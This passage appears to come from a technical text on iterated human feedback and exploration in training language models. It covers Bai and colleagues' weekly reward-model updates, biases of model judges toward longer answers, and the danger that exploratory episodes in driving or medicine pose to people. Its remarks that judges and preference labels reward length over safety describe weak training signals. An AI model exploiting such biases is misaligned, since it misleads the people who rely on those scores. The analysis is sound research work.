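In an early system for collecting labels repeatedly, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week for around five weeks. They collected 22,000 comparisons of answers from the updated models because they wanted more data on high-scoring answers, where the reward model had become less reliable.

They then trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset came from the initial model, and the other mixed equal parts from the initial model, the best of several sampled answers, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This supports collecting labels on improved answers, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates.

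Bai and colleagues worried that training would make the model's answers less varied. They partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the model at once, from different points in training. This is a form of exploration, but it has no bonus for uncertainty.

Training in repeated rounds is still standard. In his December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert describes modern training after the initial text-prediction stage as many rounds in which the model produces new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer trains on the results. His outline of how DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, alternates between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. Neither outline includes an exploration bonus.

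The scores in such rounds often come from models, so a new round of answers may include no new human labels. Model judges also have biases. In the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, they chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, more often than people did. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of cases.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the closest thing to a developer's account of deliberate exploration. Their prompts came from an internal collection that the company routinely uses for this stage of training. But their method has no optimistic bonus, and they don't say that any product uses the method. Developers publish few details of their training, so some may use an optimistic bonus without reporting it.

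### When an exploratory episode can hurt someone

A paid annotator can label a language model's answer without acting on it, so the risk is small, though Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that they might see upsetting content. In driving or medicine, a learner that needs a label for a real trajectory has to run it first, and someone may be hurt before the label arrives.

Regret bounds offer little protection against rare but serious harm. Suppose an unfamiliar driving manoeuvre is as good as the usual one, except that it causes a crash in one trip out of 1,000. If a crash gets a thumbs down and every other trip a thumbs up, the manoeuvre adds only 0.001 to the regret per trip. Over 1,000 trips its regret is 1, which is excellent by the standards of the earlier sections, but the probability of at least one crash is 63%. If a late arrival also gets a thumbs down, the learner can't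 tell it from a crash by the label alone.

Before it has any data, an optimistic learner assumes the most favourable crash rate its model allows, which may be zero. The learner would need about 3,000 trips with passengers aboard and no crash to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

In medicine, a learner that explores treatments using preference labels could also harm a patient and still receive a favourable label. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between clinical answers with separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. Preferred answers tended to score worse on the safety-critical qualities and were systematically longer.

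A designer can reduce the danger by running uncertain episodes in a simulator, or by letting a person take over, as the operators of the laundry-folding robots sometimes did. The designer can also make the learner optimistic about reward but pessimistic about harm, so that it tries only policies whose worst plausible accident rate is acceptable. The learner then needs evidence of safety from outside its own trials, and may never try a better policy that lacks such evidence.
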